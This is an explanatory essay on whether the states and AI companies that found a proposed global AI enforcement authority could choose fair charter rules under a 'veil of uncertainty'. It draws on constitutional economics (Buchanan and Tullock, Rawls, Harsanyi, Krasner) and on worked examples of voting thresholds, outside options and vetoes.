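# Can the founders of a world AI enforcer be placed behind a veil of uncertainty?

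## What founding a world enforcer involves and what a veil is meant to do

A world enforcer is a proposed global authority with the power to compel states and companies, limited to enforcing a few prohibitions, such as a ban on certain weapons or on AI systems above a set size. None exists. An authority strong enough to stop a great power from building a forbidden weapon would also be worth capturing, because whoever controlled it could enforce the prohibitions against rivals but not allies. The first chance to capture it comes when its founders (the states, companies or other parties that negotiate it) write its charter. A founder could secure a permanent seat, a veto or an exemption for its own laboratories in the charter, and would then not need to bribe inspectors later.

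The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that people who cannot foresee their own future positions will agree on fair rules. If they were right, the founders of an enforcer could agree on fair rules without being good people, as long as they were uncertain about their own futures. But founders would know which state or company they represent, and would probably have a fair idea of how each clause would treat it. The question is whether they could still be uncertain enough for the argument to apply.

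### Who proposes an enforcer, and what its charter must settle

Calls for a global prohibition were frequent in 2026. In September, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) without waiting for another warning shot. The next day, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed world leaders' recent calls at the United Nations to rein in the AI race and asked for practical solutions.

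The purest version of a world enforcer is a "night watchman", named after Robert Nozick's term for a government that keeps the peace and does little else. Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes that the leading powers jointly build a superintelligent AI to prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences that might overpower it. But Neyman also wants the system to block early claims to outer space, AI-enforced authoritarianism and extortion in negotiations between countries. Blocking extortion would require someone to decide which threats are fair. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes putting a similar system aboard every craft that leaves the solar system.

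More conventional designs rely on treaties and human inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several, including an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and a global "pause button" for computing power. Nearly all of these designs depend on monitoring technology that is not yet good enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes giving a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to halt a company's development work.

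Whatever its form, the enforcer needs a charter that settles its mandate, seats, voting rules, exemptions, budget and amendment procedure. Diplomats have negotiated some of these issues separately before. A United Nations record shows that in the 1990s negotiations on the nuclear test-ban treaty, one negotiator handled funding, another the composition of the Executive Council and another on-site inspection.

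The fullest draft agreement for AI is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It defines the mandate numerically. States may not allow anyone to train an AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and training runs above 10^22 need approval. The head of the technical staff can change these limits immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council agrees.

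That council begins with two seats, one for the United States and one for China. Scher and colleagues expect states to negotiate any further seats according to their bargaining strength. The test-ban treaty instead divides its council's 51 seats among six regions, from seven for Eastern Europe to ten for Africa, according to the Arms Control Association. A formula like this gives small states a place, but the two powers that lead in AI might not accept it.

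Voting is even harder. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence to 2040, mostly leaves disagreements to bargaining. In one episode the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. A critic objected in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) that bargaining is not a decision procedure, and that the scenario lacks one because any procedure acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China. One of the scenario's authors replied that bargaining while everyone's research is visible would still be better than the present situation, and invited the critic to propose something better.

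Scher and colleagues propose a rule that both the United States and China might sign. Their council acts only by consensus, so neither member can be outvoted. But a "challenge inspection", a search of a suspected site at short notice, also needs consensus, so neither country can be subjected to one without its own agreement. Routine monitoring of declared data centres would continue regardless. The draft also allows any member state, on credible evidence and as a last resort, to sabotage or even bomb a project that threatens to produce superintelligence, but enforcement would then depend on which states have the military means rather than on the council's vote.

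Exemptions can have the same effect as a veto, but less visibly. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) observes that in the nuclear regime, states with nuclear weapons or a veto in the UN Security Council can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions. Scher and colleagues would let the technical staff exempt uses such as medical software and self-driving cars, and would allow lighter monitoring of military and intelligence data centres, partly to make the agreement easier to accept. Neyman concedes that China might demand a carve-out for Taiwan, which would prevent the night watchman from stopping an invasion of the kind it exists to prevent.

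In Scher and colleagues' draft, the council's members govern the enforcer and are its only funders, on a scale they set themselves. They also control amendments. Other states may recommend changes, but the council may ignore them. Neyman also wants amendments to require a consensus of the major powers, but warns against naming the United States and China in the rule, since either might no longer matter in ten or a hundred years. Scher and colleagues name both, and an amendment could remove either country only with its consent.

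### Constitutional choice, rent-seeking and capture

Economists call the choice of rules for making later decisions "constitutional choice". Requiring consensus for a challenge inspection is a constitutional choice, while sending inspectors to a particular data centre is an ordinary decision under that rule. Economists call two of the things that can go wrong "rent-seeking" and "capture". Rent-seeking means spending resources to win privileges from an authority instead of producing anything of value, as when a chip company pays lobbyists to get a rival's product onto the list of banned hardware. Capture means that the interests an authority exists to restrain control it, as would happen if the AI companies under inspection picked the chief inspector.

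Capturing the charter has a longer-lasting effect than capturing an official. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical staff serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the council can recall them at any time. A founder that captures a seat, however, can keep it for as long as the charter stands.

### Five founders and one voting rule

In a simple example, five founding members negotiate the enforcer's charter: two leading states, two groups of other states, and one group of AI companies. Each has one vote. They must decide how many votes the enforcer needs to order a forced inspection, a search of a suspected site against the wishes of whoever controls it.

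If the suspect also votes, and votes no, a rule requiring all five votes means that no member ever has to submit to a search. If the rule requires four votes, one ally is enough to protect a violator, and if it requires three, the violator needs two allies. A lower threshold catches more violations, but it also makes it easier for a hostile bloc to order searches to steal secrets or harass a member.

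Take the two middle options and put a value on each for every member. The figures are invented, and higher is better.

| Rule | Leading state 1 | Leading state 2 | Other states 1 | Other states 2 | AI companies | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Four votes | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The leading states and the companies own most of what inspectors would want to see, so they do better under the four-vote rule. The other states do better under the three-vote rule because they have little to hide and good reason to fear a secret project. If every founder knows which column is its own and expects the figures to hold, each will argue for the rule that suits it, and the stronger side will probably get the rule it wants.

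### Two ways of not knowing

A veil is supposed to prevent this without asking anyone to be less selfish. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) explains that a chooser who lacks the information needed to favour herself can do no better than pick the rule that is best for everyone affected. Vermeule contrasts this with the separation of powers, which leaves selfish motives in place and has rival institutions check one another. James Madison preferred the separation of powers because he thought it was not practical to remove selfish motives. The founders of an enforcer cannot rely on it in the same way, because the rival institutions do not exist until the charter creates them.

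The best-known veil, the veil of ignorance, is a thought experiment in which choosers do not know who they are or will be. The philosopher John Rawls coined the phrase, and the economist John Harsanyi used the same kind of thought experiment but drew a different rule from it. Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being anybody and picks the rule with the highest average. For the five members, this means requiring three votes, which gives an average of 5 rather than 4. Rawls's chooser follows maximin, picking the rule whose worst position is least bad. This means requiring four votes, so that the worst-off member gets 3 rather than 2. The choice of voting rule therefore depends on how the chooser treats risk, even when choosers know nothing about their own identity.

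Vermeule does not think this disagreement matters much for actual constitutions, because they target self-dealing so crude that every standard of impartiality condemns it, such as officials voting themselves higher salaries. Founders could likewise write a charter that rules out exempting only one founder's laboratories, without first deciding between Harsanyi and Rawls. But they would have to decide between the two to choose between three votes and four, and to settle much of what else they would argue about.

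Real negotiators cannot forget whom they represent, and the veil of uncertainty does not require them to. It is a real condition in which choosers know who they are but cannot predict how a rule will affect them. Buchanan relied on this condition, although the word "veil" became attached to his idea only later. In Liberty Matters' *James Buchanan as Political Philosopher* (2013), Loren Lomasky contrasts Buchanan's purpose with Rawls's. Rawls strips his choosers of time, place and personality to find permanent principles of justice, whereas Buchanan starts from wherever people are and asks which change of rules they could all accept.

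Vermeule writes that on Rawls's method the chooser knows what a decision will do to A and to B, but not whether she is A or B. Under the rules found in actual constitutions, she usually knows that she is A, but is unsure whether A or B will gain more. For example, an official who regulates the stock market and holds her shares in a blind trust knows who she is, but cannot tell which of her decisions would raise their value. In the table above, the veil of ignorance hides from a founder which column is its own, while the veil of uncertainty lets it know its column but leaves it unsure of the numbers in the table.

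The first leading state should want the three-vote rule if it thinks its chance of still being ahead in the years when inspections matter is below two-thirds. Call that chance *p*, and suppose the state expects that otherwise it will be in the position the other states occupy now. The three-vote rule is then worth 2*p* + 9(1 − *p*) to it, and the four-vote rule 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is two-thirds. Below that, the state should want three votes even though that rule would hurt it as leader. Its interest then coincides with that of the other states, as long as they do not expect to overtake it. The companies will still hold out for four votes if the contest between states leaves their figures unchanged.

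Different figures would change the threshold, but there would still be one, and this separates the two veils in practice. Everyone in Rawls's thought experiment is completely ignorant of who they are. Uncertainty comes in degrees, and a leading state that puts its chances of staying ahead at nine in ten will bargain much like one that is sure, even if it sincerely admits that it might fall behind.

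There are four views on whether real founders could be uncertain enough. Buchanan and Tullock hold that general, long-lasting rules create enough uncertainty by themselves. Lomasky doubts this, because people can often work out quite precisely how much a new rule will hurt them, and states and AI companies employ staff to do so. A third view is that the AI race itself provides the veil. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that great powers have most to gain from a deal while neither can tell which of them would otherwise win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The fourth view is that the founders might create a veil through procedure, using what Vermeule calls veil rules, which make decision-makers uncertain who will gain from their decision.

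## The case that lasting, general rules make founders impartial

Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) is about citizens deciding how their own government will make decisions, not about a world authority. Many of its examples involve roads, taxes and zoning. The citizens are uncertain because they are choosing a rule for a long series of later decisions and cannot tell how they will fare in each one. If this uncertainty is enough to make citizens impartial, it might also be enough for states and AI companies.

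### The two costs of a voting rule

The argument begins with one member of a group, who asks how many members should have to agree before the group acts. Under any rule, the member expects two kinds of cost. "External costs" are losses from other people's actions, including group actions the member opposes. "Decision-making costs" are what the member gives up to take part, mostly the time and effort of reaching agreement.

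Under the loosest rule, any member can order the group to act. "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", the sixth chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book, gives the example of a town where any resident can have a street repaired and property taxes rise automatically to pay for it. Each resident gets the whole benefit of his own repair but pays only a small part of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. If two residents have to agree, fewer wasteful repairs go ahead, and external costs keep falling as the required number rises. They reach zero only under unanimity, when every member can veto a decision that would harm him.

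Decision-making costs, by contrast, rise as more people must agree. When a proposal needs only a few supporters, the others can replace anyone who asks too much for a vote, but they can't do this near unanimity. Each voter then has a monopoly on a vote the group needs, and can hold out for most of the benefit. Buchanan and Tullock include agreements that are never reached in these costs, and suspect that the costs could approach infinity in a large group.

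The member adds the two costs and picks the number of votes at which the total is lowest. That number depends on the decision. When the group could take away established rights, as when a zoning board changes the permitted use of land, Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity. For everyday public services, they expect people to accept a lower number. They give simple majority no special status, and doubt that 51% is much better than 49%. By this reasoning, an enforcer should need more votes to search or close a data centre than to read its meters. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty roughly follows this pattern, requiring consensus for a challenge inspection but not for routine monitoring.

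### Why selfish members might agree

This is only one member's calculation, and the group still has to choose a rule. Buchanan and Tullock assume that it does so unanimously, because otherwise the members would need a rule for choosing the rule, and another rule for choosing that one. But requiring unanimity at this stage seems to bring back the holdout problem, because a founder whose signature is essential can demand a privilege in exchange for it.

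Buchanan and Tullock answer that a founder who is uncertain enough will not know which privilege to ask for. *Constitutional Uncertainties*, a later defence of their argument, explains that people want a high voting threshold for proposals they oppose and a low one for proposals they support. A founder who cannot predict the proposals, or which side of them it will be on, has no selfish reason to prefer either. It must assume that it will sometimes win and sometimes lose, and choose the rule that is best for someone in that position. The other founders are in the same position. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the book's seventh chapter, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a purely selfish founder and a purely altruistic one may behave identically at this stage. Both may agree to a rule that lets the others outvote them later, because they expect easier bargaining to save them more than they lose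 from being outvoted.

Founders may still disagree at first. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players discussing the rules of a game before it starts. The players may disagree about which rules make for a good game, but none of them knows which rule will help them in a particular round. According to Niclas Berggren in The Independent Review (2014), Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg later divided a person's preference for a rule into an interest in certain outcomes and a theory of which outcomes the rule will produce. Founders might disagree in theory about whether surprise inspections deter cheating, and evidence could bring them closer together. They might also disagree because surprise inspections would expose one country's laboratories more than another's. Uncertainty could remove only this second disagreement.

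Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence of a fair rule than it looks. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) give an example of what economists call "spurious unanimity". Some voters want an amendment and others oppose it, but both groups believe that more than two-thirds of all voters are on their side, so everyone supports a two-thirds rule. Two leading states could likewise sign the same charter because each expects the other members to vote with it.

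Agreement under uncertainty also does not always favour the better proposal. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) models two factions that must both approve a project while they gradually learn which of them it will benefit. A project that is worse for everyone can be more likely to be approved than a more efficient one, partly because one faction may hurry to approve it while the other is still willing to.

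### Five members with and without a veil

The earlier example of five founders can show how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose each founder has an even chance of supporting any proposed search, independently of the others. If a search needs three votes, the outcome matches a given founder's vote 68.75% of the time, counting both searches it supported that went ahead and searches it opposed that were blocked. If a search needs all five votes, the figure is about 53%, because a founder can stop any search it opposes but gets a search it wants only when the other four agree, which happens one time in sixteen.

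The political scientist Douglas Rae argued in 1969 that simple majority gives a member the best chance of getting its way, and Taylor (1969) proved this mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. Nakada and colleagues describe a later generalisation, that if some members' success matters more than others', the best rule is a majority vote in which those members have extra votes.

So majority rule has a special status if losing a vote hurts as much as winning one helps. With forced searches, losing may hurt more, because a member that opposes a search may fear what inspectors would see. Suppose a member gains one unit from a search it supports and loses three from a search it opposes. If three members are in favour and two against, the gains total three and the losses six. If four are in favour and one against, the gains total four and the losses three. Malyshev (2019), in *Optimal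 majority threshold in a stochastic environment*, derives the general formula that a group should act only if the share of members in favour is greater than the typical loss divided by the sum of the typical loss and the typical gain. In this example the threshold is three-quarters, so a search should need four votes of five.

Buchanan and Tullock's method of adding up costs gives the same answer. The table shows a member's average cost per proposed search. The missed gains are the part of decision-making costs that comes from agreements never reached.

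| Votes needed | Member gets its way | Loss from searches it opposed | Gain missed from searches it wanted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 53% | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Two | 62.5% | 1.03 | 0.03 | 1.06 |
| Three | 68.75% | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Four | 62.5% | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Five | 53% | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| No enforcer | – | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These founders would rather have no enforcer than one that could order searches by simple majority. Buchanan and Tullock similarly argue that handing a decision to a government is worthwhile only within a certain range of voting rules. Here the range is narrow. The table leaves out the time members spend bargaining, and if collecting four votes reduced each member's benefit by more than about 0.06 per proposal, they would be better off without the enforcer.

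Now suppose the AI companies learn that they will be the usual target, and assume for simplicity that every search will be of their sites. They vote against every proposal and still lose three units whenever one passes. The other four members no longer risk their own secrets, so they lose only one unit from a search they oppose. Each of them still supports half of the proposals.

| Votes needed | AI companies | Each other member | All five together |
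|---|---|---|---|
| Three | −0.94 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| Four | −0.19 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI companies now want a five-vote rule, under which nobody ever searches them. The other members want a three-vote rule. A four-vote rule is still best for the group as a whole, but it is nobody's first choice.

Between these two cases, a founder may only suspect that it will be the target. If it puts the chance at one in five, the same as everyone else's, it prefers the four-vote rule. If it puts the chance below one in seven, it prefers three votes, because it expects somebody else to suffer. Above one in four, it prefers five. Selfish founders therefore all choose the same rule only if each puts its own chance between about 14% and 25%. Two leading states that each put theirs at 30% would insist on unanimity. With these numbers, the founders have to be almost equally worried, which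 is a much stricter condition than being unsure.

But founders who disagree about the best rule can still reach a deal. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock allow members to pay one another for their consent, as when householders near a smoking factory pay for equipment to clean the smoke. If the rule moves from five votes to four, the AI companies lose 0.19 and the other members gain 0.25 between them, so the others could compensate the companies and still gain. If it moves to three votes, the companies lose 0.94 and the others gain only 0.75, so no payment could make the change acceptable to everyone. Payments could therefore get the founders to agree to the four-vote rule even when they all know who the target will be. They would still have to settle who pays and how much, and the AI companies could hold out for almost the full 0.25.

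But the four-vote rule might not last. Nakada and colleagues call a rule "self-stable" if no alternative can win enough support under the rule itself. If four votes are also enough to amend the charter, the other four members can lower the threshold to three once they know the AI companies are the target. The founders could prevent this by requiring all five votes for an amendment.

### What exactly the founders do not know

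In the first version of the example, the founders know the stakes and the odds of support, but not who will support which search or how many will. In *The Importance of Uncertainty in a Two-Stage Theory of Constitutions* (2001), the economist Dennis Mueller finds that what founders are uncertain about affects which actions they ban or require in the constitution, which they leave to later votes, and which voting rule is best. Majority rule is best only under certain conditions.

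For example, if the founders know that a certain weapon will always harm the other members more than it helps whoever builds it, and are unsure only about who will want to build it, they can ban it in the charter without needing a later vote. But they cannot know in advance whether the evidence for searching a suspicious site will be good or how many members the search will harm. They have to wait for the case to arise, when votes help show whether the search is worthwhile. An enforcer's charter would probably need both fixed bans on a few activities and a voting rule for enforcing them.

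The best threshold also depends on how good the proposals are likely to be. In *The Optimal Majority Threshold as a Function of the Variation Coefficient* (2018), the best threshold is 50% when proposals are neutral on average. It rises to 61% if the average falls by half a standard deviation, and to about 71% if it falls by a full standard deviation. In Malyshev's example of a 21-member group facing moderately bad proposals, those that pass by simple majority make the members poorer on average.

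However, Malyshev finds that if extreme gains and losses are more common than in a normal distribution, the best threshold can fall when proposals become slightly worse. Founders who agree about the average search could therefore still choose different thresholds because they disagree about how often extreme cases will occur. This disagreement would be especially likely over an enforcer meant to prevent rare disasters.

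Founders may not even know the odds. For this situation, Nakada and colleagues propose a minimum standard that at least one member should get its way more than half the time, whatever the members' future preferences turn out to be. Requiring four votes of five fails this standard. If every proposal had three supporters and two opponents, with the members taking turns on each side, no search would ever pass and each member would get its way only 40% of the time. But the standard measures how often members get their way, not how much they lose when they don't. In the example, a search with only three supporters does more harm than good, so the group is right to reject every such search.

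### Generality and durability

All this takes the founders' uncertainty for granted. In *The Reason of Rules*, Buchanan and another economist, Geoffrey Brennan, later tried to explain where it comes from (Brennan and Buchanan, 1985). They point to two features that rules have and single decisions often lack. Rules are general, meaning they cover many cases, and durable, meaning they apply for a long time.

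Their example of generality is a dairy farmer. The farmer will fight a cut in the government's support for milk prices because he can see what it will cost him. But he might support a rule against political interference with any price. He would lose his own support but would also stop paying extra for goods that other producers have persuaded the government to protect, so he can less easily tell whether he would gain overall. Durability adds to the difficulty. A balanced-budget rule would hardly be a rule if it lasted only a year, and a person's circumstances may change over many years.

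On this account, founders' uncertainty depends partly on how they write the charter. They can easily see who benefits from a clause that exempts one named laboratory, but it is harder to predict who will benefit from a clause that exempts any laboratory that meets a published safety standard over the next fifty years. Brennan and Buchanan also think that a general rule gives people less reason to hold out. Unlike a seller, who may get a better price than others by holding out, a founder gains no special terms if everyone has to live under the same clause.

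Founders who are uncertain about their future positions can still reject a rule that gives them all an equal chance. Brennan and Buchanan (1985) imagine a rule that picks one citizen at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of becoming this dictator, but almost everyone would reject the rule, because the harm of being at the dictator's mercy far outweighs the benefit of being the dictator. They expect uncertain people to concentrate on avoiding disaster. Their chooser is therefore closer to Rawls's, while the one in *The Calculus of Consent*, who minimises expected costs, is closer to Harsanyi's. Founders who reason as Brennan and Buchanan expect might accept a less effective enforcer to rule out any chance of a hostile one.

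The farmer's example also shows why generality may be hard to achieve here. He has something to gain from the general rule because he buys many products besides the one he sells. A leading AI state has no similar range of gains to offset its loss if the enforcer has only one prohibition, such as a limit on the size of AI systems. Founders could put several prohibitions in one charter, so that a state that gives up most under the AI limit gains from, say, the enforcement of a ban on biological weapons. But each added prohibition gives the enforcer more power and the negotiators more to argue about.

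In his foreword to *The Calculus of Consent*, Robert Tollison writes of "generational uncertainty", which suggests that the rules must last long enough for people's positions to change completely. But founders may not care much about such distant years, since Brennan and Buchanan themselves argue that people discount the future more heavily when they choose collectively.

### Making privileges harder to buy

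Buchanan and Tullock made the original argument in their 1962 book without using the words "veil" or "rent-seeking". They did not yet know the early papers by Rawls and Harsanyi, and "veil" caught on only after Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. By 1985 Brennan and Buchanan were crediting the 1962 book with introducing the veil of uncertainty.

The link to rent-seeking developed separately. As Berggren notes, *The Calculus of Consent* already argued that a more elaborate political system could reduce the influence of interest groups. But Tullock did not publish his analysis of the waste involved until 1967. He argued that the cost of a tariff or a monopoly includes everything people spend trying to get or prevent it, much as the cost of theft includes the locks and the burglar's time. The economist Anne Krueger introduced the term "rent-seeking" in 1974.

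In 1980, Buchanan argued that this waste depends on the scope of government. A government that only protects people, property and contracts has few privileges to give away, so people have little reason to compete for them. This supports limiting an enforcer to a few prohibitions. Buchanan and Roger Congleton went further in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), which proposed a "generality principle" under which a majority may not treat people differently. They reasoned that a majority free to tax a minority for its own benefit will do so. If it must treat everyone equally, it can only choose among policies that affect both groups alike, so it will choose the one that is better for both out of self-interest.

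Suppose a chip company wants the enforcer to exempt its newest product from controls. An exemption for this product alone would be worth ten million dollars to the company, because it could take its rivals' customers. An exemption that had to cover every comparable chip would be worth only two million. The company would then spend at most two million on lobbying, and it might spend nothing and hope that a rival does the work. A high threshold should reduce lobbying further, because the company has to win over more members, and the last few can charge more for their support.

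But this argument about thresholds assumes that a privilege requires the authority to act. With a world enforcer, the most valuable privilege may be that the enforcer does nothing. A high threshold makes it harder to buy a search of a rival but easier to buy immunity from one, because a violator needs fewer allies to block it. It also makes mistakes hard to correct, since a bad exemption stays in the charter unless enough members agree to remove it. Generality does not have this drawback, because making a clause hard to repeal does not make it more valuable to a company if the clause exempts everyone in the same position.

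Evidence from national governments does not settle whether extra vetoes help. Berggren reports that American states with stronger second chambers, which make laws harder to pass, tend to have smaller governments. But he also cites a study in which countries with more powerful "veto players", people or bodies who must consent to a change, had larger governments. He suggests that veto players may trade favours, or may block reforms once government has grown. Both could happen in an enforcer. Two leading states with vetoes might protect each other's exemptions, and neither could then remove the other's without giving up its own.

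### From citizens to states

Oran Young, a political scientist who studies environmental agreements, applied the argument to states. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why states create common rules for some cross-border problems but not for others that look similar. He proposed a model of "institutional bargaining" that draws on *The Calculus of Consent* and *The Reason of Rules*. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he applied Brennan and Buchanan's veil of uncertainty to such bargaining.

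Unanimity is more natural among states than among citizens, because a state can usually refuse to sign a treaty. Young acknowledges that threats, promises and payments are still possible. He also considers political leaders critical to whether negotiations succeed, so he does not expect uncertainty alone to produce agreement.

One of Young's cases shows that a state can have balanced interests without being uncertain. West Germany produced much of the pollution that causes acid rain and also suffered badly from it. Young thought this made an agreement easier to reach in Europe than in North America. The Germans knew their position well, but it gave them reasons both to limit pollution and to keep the limits affordable. A leading AI state might be in a similar position if it feared its rivals' systems as much as it valued its own.

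International rules are also less durable than Brennan and Buchanan's argument requires. Young mentions that the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol to extend an agreement on hunting fur seals. Many people attributed the refusal to a sharp fall in the number of northern fur seals and to a belief among American animal-rights advocates that the agreement could not deal with the decline. A state that expects to be able to leave an agreement when circumstances change has less reason to worry about how a rule will affect it in fifty years.

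*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) models the veil of uncertainty among states mathematically. In the model, an alliance or treaty sends its members signals that help them coordinate, and the members can do better on average than in any stable outcome without the signals. A state that joins before the signals arrive does not know which part it will play. The arrangement is self-enforcing, so the members need no outside power to make them comply. The result concerns public goods for which the smallest contributions matter most. Global monitoring may be one of these, since a forbidden project can move to the country with the weakest inspections.

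### The conditions that Buchanan and Tullock set

Buchanan and Tullock did not claim that uncertainty would work everywhere. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* they ask when a selfish founder would support a rule designed to favour itself, and list six conditions that must all hold:

1. The founder can predict what kinds of issue will come up.
2. It can predict how some of them will turn out under the generally best rule.
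3. Some of those outcomes are worse for it than they would be under a different rule.
4. It can identify a rule that would improve them.
5. What it gains on these issues exceeds what it loses on all others, including those it cannot foresee.
6. Everyone else agrees to the rule.

They accept that the first four may often hold. Their case depends on the last two, and a narrow enforcer weakens the fifth. A national constitution covers so many issues that a founder can hardly know whether a biased rule will help it overall. If the enforcer deals only with AI systems above a certain size and a few weapons, the bias could backfire on fewer other issues. Buchanan's remedy for rent-seeking, a government with little to do, leaves fewer privileges to compete for, but it also reduces the uncertainty that keeps founders impartial.

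The sixth condition is more robust, since a member that can veto the charter will not accept a clause written against it. But unanimity protects members only from becoming worse off than they would be without an agreement. A powerful founder can still refuse every charter that does not give it a privilege, and weaker founders may decide that a biased enforcer is better than none. Buchanan and Tullock rely on uncertainty to prevent this, though they concede in a note that sharp differences in values could block unanimity even at the constitutional stage. The records of real constitutional conventions offer a way to test whether uncertainty has the effect they expect.

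Buchanan and Tullock's most important restriction is that the founders must negotiate as equals, in the sense that their differences don't provide a predictable basis for lasting coalitions. They write that a group which knows it is dominant would never choose, on economic grounds, rules that give others an equal part in government. They say that their analysis has "little relevance" for a society sharply divided into identifiable groups, if the division produces predictable coalitions and one of them clearly has the advantage when the constitution is written.

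Buchanan and Tullock then warn against making too much of this, because very different groups can still meet the condition as long as people can move between them, which tends to keep coalitions from lasting. The theory fails completely only for groups that do not effectively form a society. For an enforcer, the equivalent of moving between groups would be a real chance that a leading state falls behind or that another state catches up. If the United States and China both expect to remain the two leading AI powers for as long as the charter matters, Buchanan and Tullock's text gives no reason to think that the two countries would choose impartial rules.

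## The case that states and AI companies know their positions too well

Sceptics think that leading states would expect to keep their lead. A citizen who accepts a constitution may later change jobs, move to another region or grow rich, but a state has fewer ways to change. In thirty years it will probably have the same territory and neighbours, and its officials already know how many warheads and how much computing power it has. States usually rise and fall slowly enough that a government can expect to keep most of its rank for as long as it cares about. An AI company's future is less secure, but its managers know how its models compare with those its rivals have released, how many chips it has ordered and what it has not yet released.

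Young (1980) wrote in *International Regimes* that real negotiators are "virtually never" behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Sceptics argue that the founders of a world AI enforcer would not be behind even the weaker veil of uncertainty.

### Agreeing to cooperate and fighting over the terms

Much of the theory behind this case comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). At the time, many scholars of international cooperation looked to mistrust and poor information to explain why states fail to create rules that would benefit them all. Krasner found that in global communications, the problem was that states disagreed about which of several possible sets of rules to adopt, though each would be better for everyone than no rules.

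Economists say an arrangement is on the "Pareto frontier" when nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. With radio, for example, every country wants some division of the frequencies, because every country loses if transmitters interfere with each other. But countries that already broadcast want to keep the frequencies they use, while latecomers want a reserved share. More trust or better information will not settle this dispute, because both sides already understand the problem.

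Krasner argues that power determines the outcome of negotiations between states. A powerful state can influence who takes part, who moves first and what the others lose by refusing. States created no common rules for broadcasting across borders or photographing other countries from satellites, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on principles. They did create rules for radio frequencies and telecommunications, where no state could get what it wanted by acting alone, and those rules changed as the balance of power changed.

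Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) questions whether states always gain from the rules they accept, as they do in Krasner's account. If some states can go ahead without the others, those left out can no longer keep the old situation. A state may then join because membership is better than exclusion, even though it would have preferred that nobody had started. One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement, which Mexico sought after the United States and Canada had signed a trade agreement without it.

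This weakens Buchanan and Tullock's reliance on unanimity, because a veto over the charter does little to protect a founder if stronger founders can make life without an agreement worse. Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* welcomed Gruber's explanation of why states join institutions but disagreed with his account of why institutions have become so numerous and strong. The argument about a world enforcer depends only on the explanation of why states join.

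### What an outside option buys

A party's outside option is what it can expect to get without an agreement. The next table adds outside options for the five founders from the earlier example. The figures for the three-vote and four-vote rules are unchanged, and the new ones are also invented.

| Arrangement | Each leading state | Each group of other states | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 4 | 2 | 2 |
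| Three votes | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Four votes | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Four votes, plus vetoes for the leading states | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Enforcer run by the leading states alone | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose first that nobody can set up an enforcer alone, which rules out the last row. The leading states refuse the three-vote rule because they would rather have no enforcer, and the other states refuse to give the leading states vetoes for the same reason. That leaves only the four-vote rule. The three-vote rule has a higher average, but nobody can make the leading states accept it.

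Now suppose the two leading states can build an enforcer by themselves. Their threat to do so is believable because acting alone would give them 6 each, while the four-vote rule would give them only 5. The other states' outside option falls from 2 to 0, so they accept a charter with vetoes, which is worth 1 to them. All five founders sign, and the other states end up worse off than if nobody had proposed an enforcer. The vetoes move two points from each group of other states to each leading state without adding to the total, which is the kind of conflict Krasner describes.

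The threat works only while the leading states don't need anyone else. If another group of states makes the machines that produce advanced chips, and could sell them to outsiders, an enforcer run by the leading states alone might be worth only 3 to the leading states, less than having no enforcer. The group could then ask for a guaranteed seat or a veto of its own. The AI companies might also gain leverage if a country outside the agreement offered to host their data centres. If this raised their outside option from 2 to 5, they would reject the four-vote charter until somebody offered them an exemption worth at least one point.

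A leading state that really is unsure of its future may still want a veto. Suppose the charter names the state, so that it keeps its veto even if it falls behind, and that the charter is worth 5 to it in that case. If *p* is its chance of staying ahead, the veto charter is worth 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*). That is two points more than the four-vote rule for any *p*. It is also more than the three-vote rule, which is worth 2*p* + 9(1 − *p*), when *p* is above 4/9, or about 44%.

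In the earlier example, a state with an even chance of staying ahead preferred a three-vote rule to a four-vote rule. If the charter offered that state a veto by name, it would choose the veto over either rule. If the veto belonged to whichever states were ahead at the time, the state would prefer the three-vote rule again, because it would expect 5.5 from that rule and only 4 from the veto. So uncertainty may not make a founder impartial if the charter can name the founder and protect it from its own decline.

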